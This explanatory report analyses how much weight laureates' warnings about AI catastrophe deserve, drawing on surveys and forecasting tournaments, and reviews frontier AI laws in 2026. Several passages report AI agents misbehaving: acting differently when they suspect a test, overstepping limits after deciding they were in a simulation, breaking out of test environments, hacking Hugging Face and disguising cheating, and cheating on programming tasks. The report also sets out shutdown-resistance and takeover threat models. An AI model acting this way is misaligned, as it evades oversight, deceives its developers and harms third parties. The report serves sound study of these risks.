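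Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of test runs and suspects a test in 90% of them. If suspicion doesn't affect its behavior, it will also misbehave in about 3% of similar real tasks. But if it misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect a test, all the bad runs come from the remaining 10%, so it misbehaves 30% of the time when it believes a task is real. The overall rate is 3% in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which one is true.

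A test can also make a model look worse than it would in ordinary use, because the model may overstep its limits if it treats its surroundings as unreal. Mythos 5 caused real damage in July after concluding that it was in a simulation. Researchers can partly separate the effects by repeating a test with small changes to the setting and by examining the model's internal state. Anthropic is doing both in its investigation.

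### From a bounded task to a catastrophe

The agents in all the break-ins were working on tasks that people had given them, and no break-in is known to have caused a death or lasting damage to a society. To cause the loss of control that Hinton and Bengio fear, an agent would probably have to keep pursuing an aim after its task had ended, survive a determined search, and gain power over something many lives depend on. No agent is known to have done all of this in any incident of 2026.

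AI systems have in some respects moved closer to what the warnings predicted. In 2025 Bengio considered long-term planning the main ability AI lacked, and a year later hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated their work for days and found flaws that people had missed. Sabin (2026) reported in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay in their test environments, and that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent such incidents.

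Recklessness could cause a disaster even if no agent develops a lasting aim of its own. Claude harmed a security company it did not know existed because Claude's software spread to whoever installed it. The same disregard for side effects would be far more dangerous in an agent with access to a power grid or a laboratory that handles viruses. The damage would depend on what people had connected the agent to, which they can still limit. Nobody can calculate the chance of such a disaster from how often agents cheat on programming tasks, since the consequences of a failure matter as much as its frequency.

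The evidence about lasting aims is much thinner. METR's assessment also left out indirect ways of weakening human control, in which AI makes it easier for later systems to seize power rather than seizing it itself. A test that lasts a few hours or days would probably miss these.

Companies may also have missed some incidents. Anthropic's earliest break-in happened in April, and the company found it in July only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that no agent has successfully hidden what it did.

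## How much a prize-winner's warning proves

Nobody can test an AI system that does not exist yet, so the behaviour of today's agents cannot show whether later ones could cause a catastrophe. Many people turn to experts instead, and campaigners point out that Nobel and Turing laureates are worried. A laureate's warning is evidence, but its strength depends on the laureate's expertise and on whether the other signatories reached the same view independently.

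### Six questions for an expert

Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, sets out how an argument from expert opinion works. A person is an expert in a field, a claim belongs to that field, and the person says the claim is true, so others may tentatively accept it. Walton, a philosopher who studied everyday reasoning, calls such an argument defeasible, meaning that it stands only until someone raises a doubt its supporters cannot answer. He lists six questions that can raise one:

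1. How credible is the expert?
2. Does the claim fall within the expert's field?
3. What exactly did the expert say?
4. Is the expert personally reliable?
5. Do other experts agree?
6. What evidence supports the claim?

In the computer model of argument that Walton uses, a critic who says that an expert is unreliable or that other experts disagree has to back this up. But anyone may ask for the expert's evidence, and the argument from the expert's opinion fails if nobody supplies any.

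Critics can easily show that laureates disagree, since LeCun and Sutton reject the warnings, and that campaigners often overstate what the laureates said. Signing the 2023 sentence about extinction, for example, does not mean that the signatory thinks extinction is likely. The warnings are better supported than they were in 2023, because Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors have published their reasoning, and experiments now support parts of it. A reader who can follow that reasoning should judge it directly, and the prize then adds little to the case.

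A successful objection to an expert does not prove the opposite of what the expert said. Walton illustrates this with an example from the philosopher John Pollock. Someone sees an object that looks red and then learns that a red light is shining on it. The object may still be red, but its appearance is no longer a reason to think so. Similarly, showing that Hinton is a poor forecaster would remove his word as a reason to think AI is dangerous, but it would not show that AI is safe.

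The philosopher Moti Mizrahi thinks an expert's opinion is always weak support for a claim, because studies have found experts only slightly more accurate than chance. Walton replies that Mizrahi considers only the bare claim that an expert said something and ignores the other conditions. Still, Mizrahi's doubt applies more strongly to an AI catastrophe than to a medical diagnosis, because doctors often learn within weeks whether a diagnosis was right, and no AI researcher has had such practice at predicting catastrophes. Walton also warns of a halo effect, in which people give an authority too much credit and feel presumptuous for asking questions, and few titles are more likely to produce it than "Nobel laureate".

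### Whose field is an AI catastrophe?

The chemist Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against nuclear weapons. He later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical trials did not support his claims, he accused the researchers of fraud and carelessness. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) uses Pauling as an example of an expert who judges questions in a field where he lacks the necessary evidence or skills.

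Ballantyne thinks a less obvious kind of trespassing is more common. It involves what he calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from several fields. Researchers studying what killed the dinosaurs, for example, draw on palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. An expert in one of the fields can easily mistake their field's part of the question for the whole question.

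Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a question of this kind. The table divides it into four parts and shows what each sort of laureate can be expected to know.

| Part of the question | AI pioneer | Economist | Peace laureate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can training give AI harmful aims that nobody intended? | Expert | Outsider | Outsider |
| Could an AI agent, or a person using one, kill on a vast scale? | Partly expert; biology and computer security matter too | Outsider | Outsider |
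| Will competing companies neglect safety? | Close observer | Expert | Outsider |
| Will rival governments agree on limits and keep to them? | Outsider | Partly expert | Expert, if the prize was for negotiating |

Hinton can speak with authority on how neural networks learn, but he is well outside his field when he predicts that governments will eventually cooperate. His overall estimate of the probability of catastrophe combines all four parts, so his expertise covers only some of it.

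Ballantyne suggests that experts can avoid trespassing by making conditional claims, of the form "if another field shows this, then that follows". Acemoglu did so when he and Lensman worked out how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might prove disastrous. He went further when he signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition that makes sense only if the danger is real. His paper is therefore better evidence than his signature, although he had a good opportunity to learn the technical arguments as an adviser to Bengio's international assessment.

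Juan Manuel Santos won the Peace Prize for his efforts to end Colombia's long civil war. He knows more than most computer scientists about whether enemies can make a deal and stick to it, but he has no special expertise on whether an AI system could escape human control.

Ballantyne says trespassers can defend themselves by arguing that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that their own evidence settles the matter, or that their skills carry over. He expects the last defence to be among the most common. Skills do sometimes carry over. In a 1908 experiment that researchers repeated in 1941, boys shot at a target under water, where refraction makes objects appear to be in the wrong place. When the experimenters changed the depth, boys who had learned about refraction adjusted faster. But Ballantyne warns that skills transfer less easily between distant fields, and that people who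 fail to transfer them often believe they have succeeded.

The antinuclear campaigners who wrote to AI engineers in The Nation rely on this defence. Scientists in both fields have come to regret a race they joined, so the campaigners' experience applies well there. It applies badly to monitoring, because inspectors can count missiles and track uranium, but anyone with enough computers can copy a model's weights.

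In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley consider trespassing on another field defensible more often than most philosophers do, provided the outsider also knows how and to whom to defer. A peace laureate meets this condition by saying that leading AI scientists are divided and alarmed, and that governments should investigate. But a laureate who defers to Hinton and Bengio on the technical question adds no technical evidence to theirs.

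### Choosing between laureates who disagree

Goldman (2001) asked in *Experts* how a layperson can reasonably decide which of two rival experts to trust. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, credentials, signs of bias, and past record.

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a Turing Award for the same work, so the award doesn't help in deciding whose view of AI risk to believe. The judges were recognising what the three had built and did not assess their ability to predict its effects.

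A layperson may not be able to check experts' technical claims, but can notice whether each expert answers the other's objections. Goldman regards doing so as a modest sign of superior knowledge, and warns that a polished speaker can fake it. Neither side in this debate has clearly answered the other. LeCun responded to Stuart Russell's example of a coffee-fetching robot that resists being switched off by proposing safeguards in the robot's objective, but did not show how they would cover every kind of resistance. Hinton and Bengio have not shown that trained networks hold goals stable enough for the shutdown argument to apply. An attentive listener should probably end up less certain than any of these experts.

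As evidence of bias, Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Money could distort judgement about AI too, and not just among developers, since LeCun has a company to promote and Bengio raises funds for LawZero. Goldman also describes a bias that is harder for outsiders to detect, in which a whole research community exaggerates its findings to attract funding. Sceptics could say this of AI safety research, and worried researchers of AI in general.

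Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the most useful guide to whether to trust them. Laypeople can check some of that record themselves. Only specialists can now say whether a solar eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether they were right. Hinton worked on neural networks for decades while many AI researchers considered them a dead end, and anyone who has used a chatbot can see that he was right. But LeCun and Bengio share most of that record, so it is evidence that all three understand the technology, not evidence of which one is right about its dangers.

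*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, gives reasons to doubt that evidence of this kind can reliably lead a layperson to a better-justified judgement. That doubt seems too pessimistic when one expert is plainly corrupt or incompetent, but it is reasonable when the dispute is among three people who won the same prize.

### Ten signatures or one argument

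The remaining evidence on Goldman's list is the number of experts on each side, which most headlines about laureates emphasise. This number can be very strong evidence or nearly worthless, depending on how the experts reached their views.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a serious danger, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a laureate is three times as likely to sign a warning if the danger is serious as if it is not. One signature multiplies the odds by 3. Ten signatures from laureates who each investigated separately multiply the odds by 3¹⁰ = 59,049. The odds become 6,561 to 1, so the reader should be almost certain of the danger.

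Now suppose one laureate thinks of an argument and the other nine sign because they trust it. If the argument is wrong, all ten are wrong together. Goldman shows why the extra signatures add nothing. For two signatories, X and Y, and a claim H, the odds multiply by

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

The first fraction is the 3 from before. The second is the probability that Y signs after X has signed if the claim is true, divided by that probability if the claim is false. If Y always follows X, the second fraction is 1/1. If Y follows X 80% of the time whether or not the claim is true, it is 0.8/0.8, also 1. Y can refuse in that case, but Y's signature still adds no evidence. If all ten signers rely on one shared argument, their signatures together multiply the odds by about 3, giving odds of 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%.

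Real signatories probably fall between these extremes. The middle row of the table assumes that, once the first laureate has signed, each of the others has a 60% chance of signing if the danger is serious and a 50% chance if it is not.

| How ten laureates reached their view | Odds multiplied by | Resulting chance of serious danger |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | 59,049 | 99.98% |
| Partly separately | about 15 | 63% |
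| From one shared argument | 3 | 25% |

Goldman counts an expert as partly independent if they hear a colleague's reasons, look for flaws and then agree. Bengio qualifies, because he knew the arguments for years before ChatGPT changed his mind. Hinton has his own reason for concern, which is how easily digital networks share what they learn. But the two are old colleagues and co-authors, and many signatories from other fields probably rely on them. A laureate who signs most appeals they receive adds even less evidence, because they would have been almost as likely to sign if the danger were small.

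Judging the weight of these warnings also means counting the laureates who did not sign. Roughly 300 Nobel laureates and 50 Turing Award winners are alive. Only eighteen, or about one in twenty, have documented signatures on the main statements since 2023, excluding the one on the economy.

The other laureates' silence is weak evidence against the danger. Suppose 6% of laureates would sign if the danger were serious and 2% if it were not, which keeps the ratio of 3. Each laureate who does not sign then multiplies the odds of serious danger by 0.94/0.98, or 0.96, which barely changes them. Applying that factor once for each of the 332 who did not sign would repeat the mistake of treating people as independent, and would divide the odds by about a million. Many of the 332 may never have received an invitation. Others may dislike petitions, disagree with one clause, or feel that a discovery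 about cell membranes does not qualify them to comment on AI.

### What AI researchers believed in 2023, and since

A survey of a whole field avoids some of these problems, because the organisers choose whom to ask. In the best-known one, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. They ran the survey in autumn 2023, and about 15% of the people they invited took part.

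In response to one version of a survey question, 1,321 people estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because some people gave very large figures. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Yet 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Hinton's 10–20% was therefore higher than the typical researcher's answer, but not unusual.

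The wording of a question can change the answers by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some participants when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast was an even chance by 2047. They asked others the same question about every occupation, and the date moved to 2116. Researchers whose forecasts depend this much on wording are unlikely to have precise views on extinction.

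Survey results also depend on who takes part. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that people who are optimistic about AI's potential may be more likely to enter the field. Selection can also favour people who are worried about AI. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard University gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a slightly altered version of the extinction question.

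The 2023 results seem to be the latest published. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, told a forum user in July 2025 that results from 2024 "should be out soon" (AlexChalk, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, 2025), but the blog of her organisation, AI Impacts, still listed none in January 2026. Researchers' opinions may have changed a lot since 2023, especially after the summer's break-ins.

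Individual estimates are more recent but hard to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from current and former AI company employees. Geoffrey Irving put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Published lists can also be carelessly compiled. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives Hinton's estimate as about 50%, close to his private impression, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the 10–20% he reached after allowing for other people's views.

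Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* to find out why their views differ so widely. They fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Many knew little about AI safety, and only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind the shutdown argument. The experts least familiar with safety research were also the least worried about a catastrophe.

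This weakens any appeal to what most AI researchers think, since many of them are also judging a question outside their expertise. A specialist in image recognition may never have studied how an agent might resist shutdown. But the finding does not show that learning about the subject makes people worry, because people who are already worried are more likely to study AI safety.

### Experts against skilled forecasters

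If AI experts have no special skill at prediction, perhaps superforecasters should make the predictions instead. These are people who have done exceptionally well at forecasting political and economic events, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites evidence that they keep up this performance for several years.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, brought 80 superforecasters together with 89 experts in a tournament on threats to humanity. Participants made forecasts, explained them, and tried to change one another's minds. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and about 2%.

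By 2025 the organisers could check 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the outcomes that occurred.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
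| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues made a similar mistake. They gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. Alpöge and Claude proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, after three years.

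Both groups in the tournament expected too much progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate all technology. Not every AI forecast has been too low either, since Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was mostly accurate for tests of AI research skills. Three quarters of those forecasters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI above 10%, so people can be alarmed about the future and still judge the next year soberly.

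Accuracy on the tournament's questions with known answers does not settle the dispute over extinction. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and the more accurate participants did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of the long-term risk. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple rule that current trends would continue.

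Discussion has not closed the gap either. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed worked together to find out why. The worried experts gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Better information would normally bring such estimates closer, so a difference this large probably comes from starting assumptions, such as whether AI is more like earlier inventions or the arrival of a more intelligent species.

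Experts and superforecasters agree much more about smaller disasters. Between May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel about the chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert put it at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Members of the public said 35%.

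The median expert estimated a 2% chance, if AI progress to 2030 is slow, of a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The estimate rose to 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030. Someone who underestimates AI's progress will therefore underestimate the risk, but only by a limited amount. Suppose someone gives the rapid scenario a 20% chance and the slow one 80%, ignoring anything in between. The overall risk is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 60% increases the risk to 6.8%.

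Superforecasters have moved closer to the experts on how much AI will change society. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040 between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters by about twice as much. Even so, AI was again progressing faster than they expected. In April and May they predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete software tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% reliability, but one model had reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

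### What became of earlier declarations

Laureates have been signing joint warnings for more than seventy years, and some of those warnings can now be compared with what happened. On 9 July 1955, Bertrand Russell presented a manifesto in London that he, Albert Einstein and nine other scholars had signed. Nine of the eleven, including Pauling, already held Nobel Prizes. The signatories warned that war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race" and urged governments to settle disputes peacefully.

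Several signatories were physicists, and an American test in 1954 had already shown how far deadly fallout could spread. They were describing the effects of a weapon that existed, whereas Hinton and Bengio mostly worry about systems that nobody has built. The manifesto also contains an early version of Field's finding: "the men who know most are the most gloomy." It led to the Pugwash conferences, which gave scientists from both sides of the Cold War a place to discuss arms control. No nuclear war has followed, but this does not prove the warning was exaggerated. Such warnings may have made leaders more careful, or the world may have been lucky.

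In 1992 laureates signed two environmental declarations with very different messages. The Heidelberg Appeal, released for the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro that June, attacked an "irrational ideology" opposed to scientific and industrial progress. In November the Union of Concerned Scientists published the World Scientists' Warning to Humanity, whose roughly 1,700 signatories included most living Nobel laureates in the sciences. It said that people and nature were on a "collision course" and that only one or a few decades remained to change direction.

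Dozens of laureates signed both the Heidelberg Appeal and the Warning. This was not necessarily careless, since a person can consistently favour science-based policy and fear environmental damage. But opponents of environmental regulation could cite the appeal while environmentalists cited the Warning, and many of the names were the same. According to a 1993 internal memo from the tobacco company Philip Morris, the appeal originated in the asbestos industry. Signatories cannot control how others will use their names, and may not know who is seeking their signatures.

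The Warning's description of trends has held up fairly well. In 2017, a review by the ecologist William Ripple and colleagues found that most of the problems the Warning listed had become worse, including the loss of forests and species. The main exception was the ozone layer, which a binding international treaty had helped to protect. The Warning's deadline of "one or a few decades" is harder to assess because it is too vague to be proved wrong.

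In June 2016, 107 Nobel laureates signed a letter urging the environmental group Greenpeace to stop opposing genetically modified crops. That was more than a third of all living laureates, a far larger share than has signed any warning about AI. The statistician Philip Stark counted 41 winners in medicine, 33 in chemistry, 24 in physics, 8 in economics and 1 in peace among the signers, and asked what they knew about agriculture.

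Most of the signatories were outsiders, but on safety they relied on good evidence. The American National Academies had just reviewed the research and found no sign that eating approved genetically modified crops was riskier than eating ordinary ones. The letter was weaker where it went beyond that evidence. The signatories blamed Greenpeace for keeping Golden Rice, a variety modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency, from poor people. But breeders were still trying to make it yield enough, and no country had yet approved it for farming.

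Four famous declarations are too few to give a success rate, but they suggest that laureates are most reliable when they pass on what specialists have established, and less so when they assign blame or prescribe a policy. Specialists have established much less about AI. The United Nations panel found only that nobody can guarantee safety, so a laureate who repeats this has good support, but one who says that a catastrophe is coming goes beyond what the panel found.

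### Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton has made one forecast that can now be checked. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

Ten years later, hospitals still need radiologists. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. They used AI widely, mostly as an assistant that measured organs or flagged urgent scans. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

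His forecast covered both what AI would be able to do, which he knew a lot about, and how hospitals would respond, which he knew little about. Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors, talk to patients and take legal responsibility for a diagnosis. If medical schools had followed his advice, patients would have faced a serious shortage of radiologists.

The warning about catastrophe also relies on predicting what people will do about AI from what it can do, so it could be wrong in the same way. But Hinton has not always expected too much too soon, since he has repeatedly moved his date for dangerous AI earlier. A dangerous agent also would not depend on a hospital adopting it, as a radiology system does.

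### From a warning to a decision

A warning can justify an investigation without proving very much. If someone starts with a 1% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and treats all the laureates' warnings as a single piece of evidence that triples the odds, the chance rises only to about 3%. That is still ample reason to pay for research, test AI systems and let inspectors into the companies, since these measures cost little compared with the possible harm. The case for them hardly depends on whether Hinton or the superforecasters are closer to the truth.

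The size of the risk matters much more for expensive decisions. With Jones's cautious figures for the other terms in his formula, a 1% risk justifies spending 1.8% of national income a year on safety, and a 10% risk justifies about 15%. No number of signatures on a statement can show which estimate of the risk is right, because people who believe either one could sign it.

A signature also can't show which law would work. The people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk include some who want a prohibition and some who run AI companies. To choose between licensing, liability and a shared limit on the pace of AI development, governments need to know what each would cost, who could enforce it, and what existing rules already require. Laureates in economics can help estimate the costs, but they have to show their calculations.

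## Which rules bind AI developers, and whether more would help

As of December 2026, several governments regulate frontier AI, but most of their laws only require companies to explain how they handle risk. Laws are in force in the European Union, China and California, and those in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Of these five, only the EU and China let officials keep a model off the market, and China uses that power mainly to control what chatbots say. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, has no federal law on the safety of frontier models.

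### The laws in Europe, China and three American states

The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Every company that offers one in the EU must document it and publish a summary of its training data. The Act sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which includes loss of control among the risks to assess. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025 but still has to obey the Act.

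The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act, chiefly the rules for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, but it left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged.

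China comes closest to requiring a licence. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public any generative AI that could influence public opinion. Under a national standard, a company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. Many of the questions concern politics, discrimination and privacy. Officials can suspend a service that breaks the rules, and older cybersecurity and data laws set the fines. The 2023 rules do not cover a model that a company uses only internally, however capable it is.

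California passed its law on the second attempt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024 and convened a group of experts, whose "trust, but verify" approach shaped SB 53, according to *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

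SB 53 also requires a company to follow its own published framework. But the company decides what to promise in it, so a cautious company that promises a lot is easier to take to court than one that promises little. A company can also rewrite its framework if it publishes its reasons.

New York's RAISE Act covers developers above the same revenue threshold and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Legislators agreed to drop the ban before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, and removed it by amendment in 2026. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier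 developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Main companies covered | Main duties | Start | Can officials stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above about 10²⁵ operations | Test, reduce risks, secure the model, report incidents | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Yes |
| China's generative AI rules | Companies offering generative AI to the public | Pass a security assessment and register | August 2023 | Yes, before or after release |
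| California SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a framework and follow it, report incidents | January 2026 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish a framework, report incidents | January 2027 | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | As in California, plus yearly audits | January 2027; audits from 2028 | No |

The American fines are small. A $1 million fine equals about 18 hours of revenue for the smallest company that California's main duties cover, and about ten minutes for a company with revenue of $50 billion a year. The EU could fine that larger company $1.5 billion. In the United States, bad publicity and investor lawsuits probably worry executives more than the fine.

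Thresholds based on computing power also go out of date. Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors reported that training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient each year. If that continues, a developer that needs 10²⁶ operations to train a model this year will need only 4 × 10²⁵ for an equally capable one next year, which is below California's threshold. A state agency must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only legislators can adopt them.

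OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of these laws. California defines a critical safety incident mainly by deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe, and the break-in caused none. The definition also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents tried to disguise their cheating, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the company had to report the incident. The EU Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, so it probably did not cover the prototype that did most of the hacking. Breaking into computers is a crime almost everywhere, but the crime usually requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack.

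Much will depend on how officials interpret such definitions. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in implementing SB 53 to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

The European code of practice and SB 53 both now address loss of control, so some older criticism of the law is partly out of date. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *CONFRONTING CATASTROPHIC RISK*, complained that governments regulated only narrower dangers, such as threats to privacy and consumer safety, and did nothing specific about extinction. Their complaint is still fair in one respect, because neither the code nor SB 53 requires a developer to get permission before training a more dangerous model.

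### Company frameworks and the White House accord

In 2023 OpenAI called for licensing of powerful models. Since then the American government has turned against such controls. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on a milder rule requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Companies had already written such frameworks voluntarily.

Voluntary frameworks have the advantage that the companies that write them understand the models and can revise a test within weeks when it stops working, but those companies can also revise their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. TIME reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training more capable models unless adequate safety measures were ready, because it thought stopping alone would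 not help while rivals carried on. Both companies cited competition from rivals, as the prisoner's dilemma predicts.

The Trump administration prefers to keep the arrangements voluntary. A June 2026 executive order set up a scheme for companies to give the government early access to frontier models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses that nothing in the order authorizes a mandatory licence or approval for developing or releasing AI. Three months later, the administration refused to support international controls at the UN Security Council.

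On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the accord on superintelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor and a committee of directors to review the auditor's reports. The accord leaves open whether these steps should later become law.

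According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have now agreed to set up internal safety teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due a month later. The accord sets no date for the audits. The auditors will report to each company's own directors, who can still release a model after a bad report. Even so, the accord is more specific than most earlier promises, and outsiders will soon be able to see which companies have kept to it.

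### Three proposals before Congress

Early federal proposals offered national safety rules in return for limits on state law. The Great American AI Act would have suspended state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered it the best federal safety framework proposed by July 2026 but thought the suspension would do more harm than the framework did good. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry, civil-society and labour groups all found reasons to oppose the draft.

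The original FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced that month, also aimed to replace a patchwork of state rules. It would have required incident reports, independent audits and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that varied by the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Roll Call reported in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) that Trump's opposition to regulation made a consensus harder to find.

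Three stronger proposals are now under consideration. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) found in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
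| Stage in early December | Discussion draft | Announced on 3 December | Revised bill |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main control | Models must meet government standards, even for internal use | Developers need approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. CAISI could then forbid fully automated AI research, the development that worries Bengio most. The sponsors also promise civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses an immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan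 AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The bill's main weakness is delay. Its emergency powers would begin almost at once, but most other measures would start 18 months after it became law. METR found in 2025 that the length of task AI can complete was doubling every seven months. If that continues, it will grow about sixfold in 18 months. Congress also has to start again on the bill in January 2027, because unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress meets. Democrats will then control Congress, but they will need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to enact the bill.

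The administration may be less hostile to licensing in practice than in its orders. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the way the administration already handles new models. If companies already wait for informal approval, a law would give them published standards and a right to challenge a refusal.

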